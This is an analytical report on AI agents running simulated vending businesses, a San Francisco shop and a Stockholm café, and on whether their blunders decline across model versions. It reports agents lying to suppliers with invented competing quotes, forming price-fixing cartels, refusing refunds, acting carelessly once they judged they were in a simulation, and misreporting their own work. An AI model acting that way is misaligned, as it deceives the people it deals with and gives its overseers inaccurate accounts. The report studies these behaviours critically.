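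The dishonest suppliers make the new version much more relevant to the visible-failure claim. In the first version, an agent mostly lacked facts that nobody was hiding, such as whether a delivery had arrived. A fraudulent supplier deliberately hides its dishonesty. An agent can still protect itself, for example by comparing several quotes or placing a small order first, but only if it realises that it doesn't yet know whether the supplier is honest.

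### The leading scores, and what they leave out

The best average balance has risen as follows.

| Date | Leading model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The other figures come from Andon Labs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists no section on Vending-Bench 2, so Andon Labs is the only source for the latest record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have announced newer models since July, and one of them may have beaten that record.

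The best score doubled in about eight months, but Opus 4.7 had already achieved almost all of that increase by the spring. Opus 5 added only $245, or about 2%. That gain could easily be luck, because each model had only five runs and scores varied widely between runs in the first version.

If the best score kept doubling every eight months, it would reach $63,000 in early 2028, after about two and a half more doublings. But this projection has a poor basis, because it relies on four data points and the last two are almost level.

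A list of records also cannot go down, so the best score would gradually rise as more models took the test, even if each model's score were random. Checking whether newer models make fewer mistakes requires looking at the models that set no record as well, and two of Anthropic's did badly.

### Opus 4.8 and the fraudulent suppliers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. It did better than Opus 4.7 on nearly all of the tests in its system card, including tests of coding, office work and research, but much worse on Vending-Bench 2. Anthropic reported results at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it acts.

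| Model | Balance at Max effort | Balance at High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists Opus 4.8's failures and compares them to those of much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run, it paid more than $9,000 for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left its machine mostly empty.

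The scam payments are probably situational blunders, because an agent trying to make money probably wouldn't pay a supplier it knew was a fraud. The empty machine looks like another situational blunder. The agent could have checked its stock with a tool, as the early 2025 agents could have checked their storerooms. The high supplier prices are harder to classify, because Opus 4.8 may not have known that a better price was available, or it may have known and bargained badly.

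Some of its other failures had little to do with missing facts. In the multi-player version of the simulation, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' price and kept it there even though it could see that sales had stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning". It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, some with names that differed only in capitalization. Andon Labs presented this mainly as a waste of time, but an agent that keeps two versions of the same note can easily act on the outdated one.

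The thirtyfold increase is the closest thing to a comparison of blunders between two successive models, but it measures dollars rather than the number of blunders. Opus 4.8 may have fallen for many more scams, or for a few much larger ones. A single payment of $9,000 could account for much of the difference.

### Forgetting, or missing training?

The result surprised Andon Labs, so it tested Opus 4.8 again at High effort, and the balance nearly doubled. Andon Labs hypothesizes that long reasoning fills the context window, which holds about 69,000 tokens in this simulation, forcing more frequent compaction. An agent that reasons more briefly would then remember things for longer.

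Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at Max effort as at High, and went through more than twice as many compactions. But that does not establish that the compactions caused the losses. The instructions mention a charge of $100 per million output tokens. If the simulation deducts that charge and counts reasoning as output, longer reasoning would reduce the balance even if the agent forgot nothing. A better test would keep the effort at Max, enlarge the context window, and check whether the agent still paid the same scammers.

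Even if the hypothesis is right, it explains only part of the gap between the two models. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 earned $7,945 less than Opus 4.7, and reducing its effort to High recovered $2,795 of that, or 35%. Opus 4.8 at High still earned about half as much as Opus 4.7 at Max, even though they used about the same number of reasoning tokens and so should have filled their context windows at a similar pace. Less reasoning doesn't help in general either, since Opus 4.7 did worse at High than at Max.

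Anthropic's explanation could account for the rest. The company had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that try to exploit it. It then found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it left the training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 behaved better but was easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. Anthropic said it was working on training that would improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical.

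The same system card reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, although Anthropic's safeguards removed the difference in practice. This fits the account above, because an agent has to be suspicious of what it reads to avoid both hidden instructions and fake wholesalers.

If Anthropic is right, Opus 4.7 resisted scams largely because of specific training, and the greater general ability of Opus 4.8 did not make up for losing that training. This is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will eliminate such blunders. But it is little reason to expect them to last, because companies want agents that don't pay fraudsters and can train them accordingly. Opus 4.7 might also do less well against new kinds of scams, since its training may have included ones similar to those in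 the simulation.

### Fable 5, Opus 5 and the Arena

Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5, did not reverse the earlier drop in scores. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 9 June, reports that it scored well below Opus 4.7 at every effort setting, with all its runs in roughly the same range. Since changing the effort made little difference, forgetting caused by long reasoning does not seem to explain this result.

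When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it said that Fable 5 was still its most capable generally available model and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall. Yet Opus 5 set the record on Vending-Bench 2, so rankings in this simulation evidently depend on something more specific than overall capability.

Fable 5 was dishonest too, so honesty does not explain why it earned less. It falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had behaved in similar ways and earned much more. Deceiving people may have helped those models, but it was clearly not enough to produce a high score.

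In the multi-player version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete, each with its own machine. They can email one another, trade, and agree on prices. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option. Opus 4.8 lost to Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 then finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did.

Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tied in the Arena, at about $7,000 each. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when playing alone, a sum that TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* wrongly attributes to competitive play. Arena results are a poor guide to progress over time because an agent's balance depends on its opponents. A model could make fewer mistakes than its predecessor and still earn less if its rivals had improved more.

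### Why the balance is not a blunder rate

Harder bargaining can raise the balance a lot without reducing blunders. In an invented example, an agent sells $16,000 of drinks in a year and pays suppliers $10,000 for them, which leaves $6,000. If it paid half as much for the same drinks, it would have $11,000 left. That $5,000 difference is close to the gap between the balances of Opus 4.8 at High effort and Opus 4.7 at Max, although the real gap also includes scam payments and empty slots.

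Some of the hard bargaining involved lying. Opus 4.6 got a 40% price cut from a supplier it had lied to, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, which drew on Andon Labs' February 2026 report. Opus 5 also invented competing quotes, according to TechRepublic. An agent needs some knowledge of its situation to lie convincingly, such as what a plausible competing price would be. But profit from lying raises the balance just as profit from better management does.

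Refusing refunds is a much smaller source of profit. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the Arena. Andon Labs estimated that refused refunds were worth at most about $424 a run. That is less than 4% of the leading balance, so even an agent that paid every refund would have kept most of its gain. No comparable estimate exists for lies to suppliers.

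Andon Labs found that GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena, even though GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded all its customers, while Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid no refunds. An honest agent can therefore do well, at least against that opponent, and a decline in blunders does not have to come with more deception.

One bad decision can also move a five-run average a long way. If the run with the $9,000 membership was one of the five behind a published score, that purchase alone could have lowered the average by $1,800. For comparison, Opus 4.8's average at Max effort was $2,992.

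The agents also often know they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to fix prices, reasoning that the simulation might penalize it. Agents that reason like this could be more careless or take more risks with simulated money than with real money, so the simulation would be an imperfect guide to how many blunders they would make in a real shop.

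Andon Labs could calculate blunder rates from its records. For scams, it could count how many fraudulent suppliers each agent dealt with and how many of them it paid. This would distinguish an agent that recognises fraudsters from one that rarely meets them, which neither the balance nor the total paid to scammers can do. For stock, it could count the days when the machine had empty slots while the storeroom held goods to fill them.

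### Other simulated businesses

Researchers built many more simulated businesses in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a simulation of vending operations at different scales, surveys several of them. RetailBench gives the agent a supermarket, while Merchant-Bench and StoreBench each give it an online store. E-Commerce Bench has up to four online stores that share a warehouse. Most of these simulations, like Vending-Bench 2, score an agent mainly by how much money it makes.

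*AutoVend* criticises this approach, arguing that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Two of the other simulations go further. E-Commerce Bench, by Fan and colleagues, profiles the agent's abilities in different parts of the business. Business Arena, by Pan and colleagues, simulates a shop that sells across borders and traces gains and losses to particular actions. Business Arena's method is closer to what a blunder rate requires, because it identifies the decisions that lost money. Someone would still have to establish which of those decisions resulted from a missing fact, and how many similar decisions the agent got right.

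Andon Labs has published one comparison between successive models that gives the total number of runs, though it covers misconduct rather than mistakes. In its internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this wide would still appear about one time in ten. A similar count of scam payments would need many more than five runs per model to detect anything except a very large change.

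## Did the mistakes return when agents were given a whole shop or café?

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs put one agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both agents recruited staff and found suppliers with little help. They also bought a thousand toilet-seat covers, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and many candles. Bad ordering and forgetting returned, but selling below cost, which did the most damage in the first office shop, does not seem to have.

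### A shop on Union Street

Petersson, posting as lukaspetersson, in *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*, gave the reason for the larger job: vending machines had become too easy. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in Cow Hollow, a smart part of San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, the stock, the prices and the opening hours, as Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes, and it runs the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. It started on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop, Andon Market, opened in early April. (Pirate Wires (2026) gives the date as 1 April, and other accounts say the 10th.)

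*ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that Luna took five minutes to set up profiles on three job sites and post the vacancy. About a hundred people applied. Luna interviewed 20 of them by video call with its camera off, for 5 to 15 minutes each, and did most of the talking. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna turned down physics and computer science students because they had no shop experience, which is a sensible reason.

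*У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, recounts that Luna found painters on the review site Yelp to fit out the shop, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also commissioned a mural and arranged rubbish collection and a security system. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna wrote that it had also agreed consignment deals with local artists and started a book club. An agent's account of its own success deserves some suspicion, and Luna told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, though the shop does not sell tea.

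People do much of the work around Luna. Andon Labs obtained the permits and formally employs the staff, whose pay is guaranteed even if Luna makes a bad decision. Software checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks a rule. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the clerks greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

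### Luna's mistakes, from April to September

The worst early mistakes were in staffing. Errors in Luna's schedule kept the shop closed for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on the New York Times. Luna also scheduled too few people at weekends, the busiest time, and changed this after talking to the team. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) mentions that one hiring attempt reached a candidate in Afghanistan. These look like situational blunders, since an agent trying to keep a shop open would presumably have acted differently if it had seen the gap in the schedule or the candidate's address.

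Luna also ordered erratically. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, and they ended up among the goods for sale. It had its logo printed slightly larger than a pea, and Andon Labs' employees had to point this out. It kept buying candles, in every size and scent.

| Period | Model | Mistakes reported |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shop closed by scheduling errors; too few staff at weekends; toilet-seat covers; too many candles |
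| By late June | Unclear | Candles over-ordered repeatedly; false claim about tea; missing price tags |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | Shop opened 91 minutes late, logged as "no issue" |
| Announced in August | Unclear | Attendance policy forgotten for months |
| By September | Unclear | Electrical cover taken for a coaster; soft drink misheard as a lollipop |

The forgotten policy is the best documented of these mistakes. Luna wrote attendance rules after the opening, then lost track of them. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually asked it to search its memory for the rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

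This resembles the working test, since Luna already had the information about the lateness and decided differently once it was given the rule. But Andon Labs also asked whether the worker was still a good fit, and a manager can guess from that question what the employer thinks. Separating the effect of the rule from that of the question would require rerunning the decision with only the rule added. Andon Labs could do this, since it has already replayed the dismissal on seven leading models.

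According to News Anyway, the July incident came after the dismissal. An employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay, went silent, and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna replied "no stress, get here safe" and recorded no problem. By then it was running on Claude Fable 5, according to Andon Labs' post. Stan still named Sonnet 4.6 as Luna's model in mid-August, but Andon Labs is more likely to be right about which model it was using. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, a local television report from the shop's opening, the founders said they would switch to newer models as they came out. In this case the newer model was lenient, as the older one had been. Luna may not have compared the actual opening time with the promised one, or it may have been too accommodating, as Claudius had been with discounts.

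By September the reported mistakes were smaller. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, and had to order it from Luna by telephone. Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops. The same page quotes IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, on how Luna repeatedly mistakes a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs of the floor and keeps asking a clerk to pick it up.

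A misheard soda is a much less serious mistake than a closed shop, but it is weak evidence that the blunder rate is falling. An agent designs a logo and recruits its first staff only once, so some of the April mistakes had no chance to recur. The clerks had also learned on the job. One told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes ignores Luna's request to check something in the back because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended, and that it is "almost like I'm running the store". Another described Luna to Pirate Wires as "a damn near non-entity". If the staff quietly work around bad instructions, fewer of those instructions lead to visible mistakes.

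The coaster and the candles are evidence against a decline, because the same mistake was repeated after people had noticed it. At the end of August, Vedomosti reported that candles were still the most common item in the shop.

### What the losses say about the blunders

The SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained, and revenue was far below the token cost, the fee for running the model. A few weeks earlier, Barmann (2026) had written in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop had no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs.

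That balance seems too high given the shop's costs. Five months' rent comes to $37,500. One clerk working eight hours a day at $22 an hour, the bottom of the pay range Spider's Web gives, would add about $26,000. The shop would therefore have spent roughly $64,000 before buying any stock, yet the balance had fallen by only $40,000. Either sales were better than SFGate's description suggests, or Andon Labs was paying some of the costs from another account.

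Luna calculated that the shop had to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent takes $250 of that and the clerk $176, which leaves $74 for stock, electricity and the model. If Luna meant $500 in sales, it was too optimistic, because $74 would hardly pay for the goods sold. Luna also predicted a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely.

A human tenant who paid $7,500 a month to sell candles and board games might well have done no better than the AI agent. In long-running figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about one in five new business establishments closes within a year and about half close within five, so a shop that is still losing money after five months is not unusual. But these figures count closures, not mistakes such as forgetting to schedule staff, and Andon Market can stay open at a loss for as long as Andon Labs pays for it. A fairer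 comparison would give a human manager the same budget, lease and clerks, and have someone score both sets of decisions without knowing who made them.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. Mona was told to run a profitable, friendly café and work out the details itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with bakeries and hired baristas after telephone interviews. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the café also passed a labour inspection.

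In the first week, Mona bought 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling, so it ordered 22.5 kg of tinned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Willison (2026) quotes both stories from Andon Labs and adds that the baristas put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

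Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window. She said that once an old order drops out of it, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". That would explain the duplicate orders and surplus bread. It does not explain the 3,000 gloves, which were a single purchase, or the eggs, since Mona had failed to find out whether there was a stove. The tinned tomatoes are a third kind of mistake. Mona knew it was buying for fresh sandwiches, so it seems to have reasoned badly from facts it had.

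Mona made one expensive decision because it lacked a legal identity, not because it lacked knowledge. Many Swedish companies identify their customers through BankID, a digital identity that an AI cannot hold. Vedomosti reports that Mona signed a three-year fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall, without looking for the cheapest supplier, because Vattenfall did not ask for BankID. A better-informed agent would have met the same obstacle.

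People made up for the agent's shortcomings here too. A woman from Andon Labs who lives nearby looks after the till and technical problems, though she rarely comes in, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The baristas help with some of the ordering. One barista, Kajetan Grzelczak, told the Swedish press that ordering was not Mona's strong point but that Mona was a surprisingly good boss. In Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*, he praises its communication and the freedom he has to add dishes to the menu. He was less pleased with its late-night messages and its handling of leave.

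By May the café had sold a little over $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The Associated Press report, carried by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), said much of the money went on one-time setup costs. That is more convincing than Landymore's explanation that it went on needless supplies, since napkins and tinned tomatoes cannot have cost anything like $16,000.

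### A new model, and an emptier café

While Mona ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it spent about $38,000 and took in about $9,000, according to פוהורילס (2026) in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet. The gap is larger than the original budget, so Andon Labs must have added money. After Andon Labs switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mona began to cut the excess orders.

This is the most direct sign from either business that a newer model reduced a particular blunder, because the café, the kitchen and the job stayed the same. But it is one before-and-after comparison, without a count of orders. The café already owned thousands of gloves and napkins by then, so it had no reason to buy more. The baristas had been complaining for months, and notes of those complaints could have helped any model. GPT-5.5 also comes from a different company than the earlier model, so the change shows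 a difference between two models more than progress within one company's models.

The café lost business after a strong start. It served 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week, according to Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report that draws on the news agency AFP. In mid-May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) still described the café as a success. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of those days the token costs matched or exceeded the takings.

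That is a fall of at least 80% if each customer made one purchase. Fewer surplus orders are very unlikely to have driven customers away, so the more likely causes are the novelty wearing off and perhaps the Swedish autumn. Luna had predicted that the novelty would wear off at its own shop, writing that curiosity brings people in once and that quality has to bring them back.

### Do wider tasks hide a decline?

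Agents might be making fewer blunders on every familiar task while Andon Labs keeps giving them unfamiliar ones, which would keep the number of blunders people see roughly level. In an invented example, an older agent makes 200 familiar decisions a month and gets 10% wrong, for 20 blunders. A newer agent gets only 2% of the same decisions wrong, for 4 blunders, but it also makes 80 unfamiliar decisions and gets 20% of those wrong, for 16 more. Both agents make 20 blunders a month, even though the newer one's error rate on familiar decisions is one-fifth of the older one's.

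Andon Labs' reason for opening the shop supports half of this. If a company gives its agents a harder job whenever the current one gets too easy, they will always be working close to the point where they fail, however good they become. Newspapers add to the effect because they report agents' mistakes but rarely the routine tasks they get right.

Pricing fits the explanation well. Luna charged $28 for a mug, $14 for a handful of pistachios and $10 for a bar of soap, and the press complained that its goods cost too much. The metal cubes, by contrast, were sold at a loss. But an agent can avoid losses by charging a lot without looking up what anything cost, so high prices are weaker evidence of better knowledge than they seem. Several of the new blunders also occurred where the explanation predicts, in jobs that running a vending machine never required, such as scheduling staff and equipping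 a kitchen.

Luna and Mona both ordered stock poorly, which fits badly with the explanation that the mistakes came from new tasks, because ordering was the central task of every vending experiment. Forgetting fits badly too, since Luna lost track of its attendance policy much as earlier agents had lost track of orders and decisions. The false claim about tea resembles the supplier details and colleagues that agents invented in 2025. Ordering for a kitchen is arguably a different task from ordering for a snack machine, because it involves spoilage and equipment, but that accounts only for the mistake with the eggs, not the one with the candles. If any failed task counts as new, no evidence could count against the explanation.

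Agents probably keep making blunders partly because they are given broader tasks. But broader tasks do not explain the blunders an agent repeats in a situation it has already met.

Andon Labs could test this explanation and may already have most of the data. The test would have an old model and a new one each run both the office fridge and the shop. If the explanation is right, the new model should do much better than the old one in both places, and each should do worse in the shop than at the fridge. To avoid renting a second shop, the company could take a few hundred ordering and scheduling decisions from Luna's logs, replay them on several models as it did with the dismissal, and count how many each model gets wrong. Someone should label the decisions as familiar or unfamiliar before seeing the results.

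Rounds run by an outside group would be more convincing. AI Digest's AI Village, a public experiment in which successive models have run merchandise shops and organised events, would suit this if an old and a new model got the same goal, tools and amount of help. In September 2026 Andon Labs also opened Pion, the platform behind its own businesses, to other organisations through a waiting list. If some of these organisations keep the same kind of business through several changes of model, and record their orders as well as their profits, they could show whether the familiar blunders are disappearing.

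## How much of the improvement comes from memory, customer records, web access and set procedures?

For the second round of its office shop, Anthropic gave the agent customer records, a web browser, stock lists that showed costs, and procedures to follow. It considered one procedure, checking price and delivery before quoting, to be among the changes that helped most. But Anthropic didn't publish separate tests of each addition, so it's unclear how much each contributed. Experiments that keep the model fixed suggest that procedures written by people help a good deal. Results for memory are mixed, and agents with some kinds of memory do worse than agents with none.

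### How an agent remembers across weeks

At each step, software sends the model a block of text containing its instructions, recent messages and the results of recent tool use. The model's reply depends on that text and on its training.

When a shop's history outgrows the context window, compaction replaces it with a summary. The first Vending-Bench dropped the oldest text instead. Anthropic also offers context editing, which deletes the results of old tool calls, such as long web pages, but keeps the conversation around them. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the agent can still see that it made the call, so it can fetch the page again.

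An agent can also store facts outside its context window. The memory tool described in Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* lets a model create, read, change and delete files in a folder that remains after a conversation ends. Backlund and Petersson gave the agents in the first Vending-Bench three kinds of storage: a scratchpad for free text, a store that returns an entry by its exact name, and a database that searches by meaning. The database converts each note and the agent's query into lists of numbers, then returns the notes whose numbers are most similar to the query's.

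A stored fact prevents a mistake only if the agent saved it, retrieves it at the right moment and relies on it. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only about 73% of the time.

Agents often fail to write down what they will need to know later. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each ran a simulated start-up for a year. Each turn, the agent saw only its latest 20 turns and its scratchpad, so it never had to search for its notes. About a third of the clients were untrustworthy. After an agent accepted a job from one of them, the work grew until the deadline was nearly impossible to meet. The agent could identify these clients only from a pattern of missed deadlines. Yet in about two-thirds of the runs, the scratchpad named no client to avoid, and half of the models accepted these clients' jobs more often than if they had chosen at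 random. Failure to spot these clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem in the first Vending-Bench. It wrote long daily summaries of sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, but never retrieved any of them. Backlund and Petersson suggested that writing them might still have helped it reason. The human player made far fewer notes, mostly of suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

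Tidying an agent's notes may matter as much as keeping them. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent acted on 64% of twelve facts about its user after a clean rewrite of its notes, and on 8% without it. The test covered three histories, and the results varied widely between them.

### How a CRM differs from a notebook

A CRM stores facts in fixed fields, such as the customer, the item, the agreed price, the delivery date and whether the customer has paid. In a notebook, the agent decides what to write and where to put it. An empty price field is easier to spot than a price missing from a page of notes. The agent can also search a CRM for every order by one customer, and when a delivery date changes, the new date replaces the old one.

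The difference between a notebook and a CRM would have mattered when an employee talked the first shop out of $200 by claiming that the agent had promised him a discount. The agent may simply have forgotten to write a promise in its notebook, but if the shop enters every offer in a CRM and this one isn't there, the employee is probably making it up. Having software record each offer automatically helps keep the CRM complete, but Anthropic did not describe how much of its CRM worked that way.

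*AutoVend*, a simulation of vending operations, gives agents both kinds of memory. They can query accurate records of costs, stock, sales and finances, and they have a notebook for plans and findings that survives compaction. But four of the five agents tested did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. Evidently, agents with good records can still make many bad decisions about what to order and when to pay for a visit to a machine.

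### The tools of the second round

Anthropic had blamed many of the first round's mistakes on missing scaffolding, and most of its additions match a mistake from that round.

| Addition | Blunder it targets | How it works | What it still requires of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | Losing track of customers, suppliers and orders | Keeps entries the agent can look up | Entering facts and consulting them |
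| Stock list with purchase costs | Selling stock below cost | Always shows what the shop paid | Using the number |
| Web browser | Guessing at prices and delivery times | Opens sellers' pages and compares suppliers | Deciding to look, and judging the page |
| Payment links | Buying goods for customers who then don't pay | Collects the money before the agent orders | Sending the link first |
| Reminders | Forgetting tasks | Brings a task back at a chosen time | Setting the reminder |
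| Price and delivery check | Quoting too low and promising too early | Instructs the agent to research both before it answers | Following the instruction |

The stock list and the price check have an advantage over the rest because they don't depend on the agent realising that it needs a fact. A better browser alone would probably not have prevented the losses on metal cubes, since the first agent could already search the web. The stock list shows the agent what goods cost, but only those the shop has already bought. The price check shows it the cost of special orders, which it prices before buying anything.

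Anthropic reported that the check tended to make quoted prices higher and quoted waits longer, and both more realistic. It compared the rule to bureaucracy, in which checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes. The people running the project had watched the first agent quote carelessly for a month, and the second agent benefited from that experience through the rule, even though it did not remember it.

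Payment links, by contrast, let an agent collect the money first, so it does not need to know whether a customer is honest. In this small case the plan works even though the agent still lacks that fact, a possibility the visible-failure claim does not cover.

### The AI chief executive

The shop also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius reported to it in a Slack channel. Seymour Cash also announced that it had to approve every financial decision and that no price could leave a margin below 50%.

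Seymour Cash did not enforce them. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89% of the total. Discounts and giveaways fell after it arrived, but refunds and store credits rose over the same period, so the fall overstates the improvement.

A discount gives up part of the revenue from a sale, while a refund gives up all of it. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $5 and 10 refunds of $20 each month. Cutting the discounts by 80% would save $400, but tripling the refunds would cost an extra $400. Anthropic did not publish the actual dollar amounts, but it thought the shop might have become profitable despite its chief executive.

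Anthropic attributes this to the two agents having the same underlying model and the same weaknesses. Seymour Cash also had little independent information and mostly judged requests on what Claudius told it, whereas a human manager might remember that a customer had tried the same trick last month, or phone someone to check a story. The two agents also sometimes talked through the night about "eternal transcendence", in increasingly ecstatic language, until Anthropic curbed this with firmer prompts.

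Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom merchandise, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drinks. Anthropic attributed Clothius's success partly to this clear division of work. Splitting the job probably also gave each agent less to keep track of, although nobody measured that.

### The onion contract

An Anthropic engineer asked whether the shop would sign a contract locking in a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash welcomed the idea and, having found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, proposed 400 pounds at $0.65, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January. If the market price had risen by then, the shop would pay him the difference, and if it had fallen, he would pay the shop.

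Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which Anthropic says bans such contracts. Seymour Cash apologised and cancelled the plan.

The agents could search the web and had evidently researched onion prices, but neither seems to have looked up whether the contract was legal. The model may already have known about the act, since it is a popular piece of trivia, but nothing in the conversation prompted it to recall the act until a person mentioned it. The price and delivery check could not help either, because a procedure covers only what the people who wrote it thought to include, and they had not anticipated a legal problem.

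The agents don't seem to have read the law afterwards either. The act covers onion futures made on an exchange or under an exchange's rules, so it may not have applied to a private deal on Slack, though other rules on derivatives might have. Cancelling the deal was still sensible, but the agents accepted a plausible claim about the law as readily as they had accepted the original proposal, and as Claudius had accepted false claims from other employees.

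An agent can miss a fact because it has no access to it, because it doesn't look for it, or because nobody has recorded it. A browser provides access, and a procedure can make the agent look. Neither would have let Claudius find out whether a whole department had really voted for "Big Dawg", because no record of that existed. It would have had to ask the voters. By contrast, the attendance policy that Luna forgot was in its own memory, but it didn't look there until Andon Labs asked it to.

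In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) separated these causes experimentally. Six models used small calendar, task and mail services whose current documentation they could always find with one search. After an agent had completed a task, the researchers changed one detail without announcing it. For example, they renamed the calendar's participant field from "attendees" to "guests". The service still accepted the old name but stored the event without any participants. The documentation was complete in some tests but omitted the crucial fact in others, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the most urgent.

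| Added to the new request | Success with complete documentation | Success with incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Instruction to search the documentation | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Access to the documentation did little by itself for these agents, because those with earlier experience searched it in at most 6% of runs. Telling them to search solved the problem almost completely when the documentation contained the answer. Otherwise it barely helped, and they did better by acting, inspecting the result and correcting it. A shop agent can do this with a trial order or a small price change, but not with a signed contract.

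### Why the shop cannot apportion the credit

Anthropic's chart of the business marks when the CRM arrived and when new machines opened, and the company wrote that changes to the set-up "seem to have stabilized" the results. But the model, the other tools and the customers' behaviour were changing too, and Anthropic also credited better prompts with reducing the unwise discounts. Any of these could have caused a good week after the CRM arrived.

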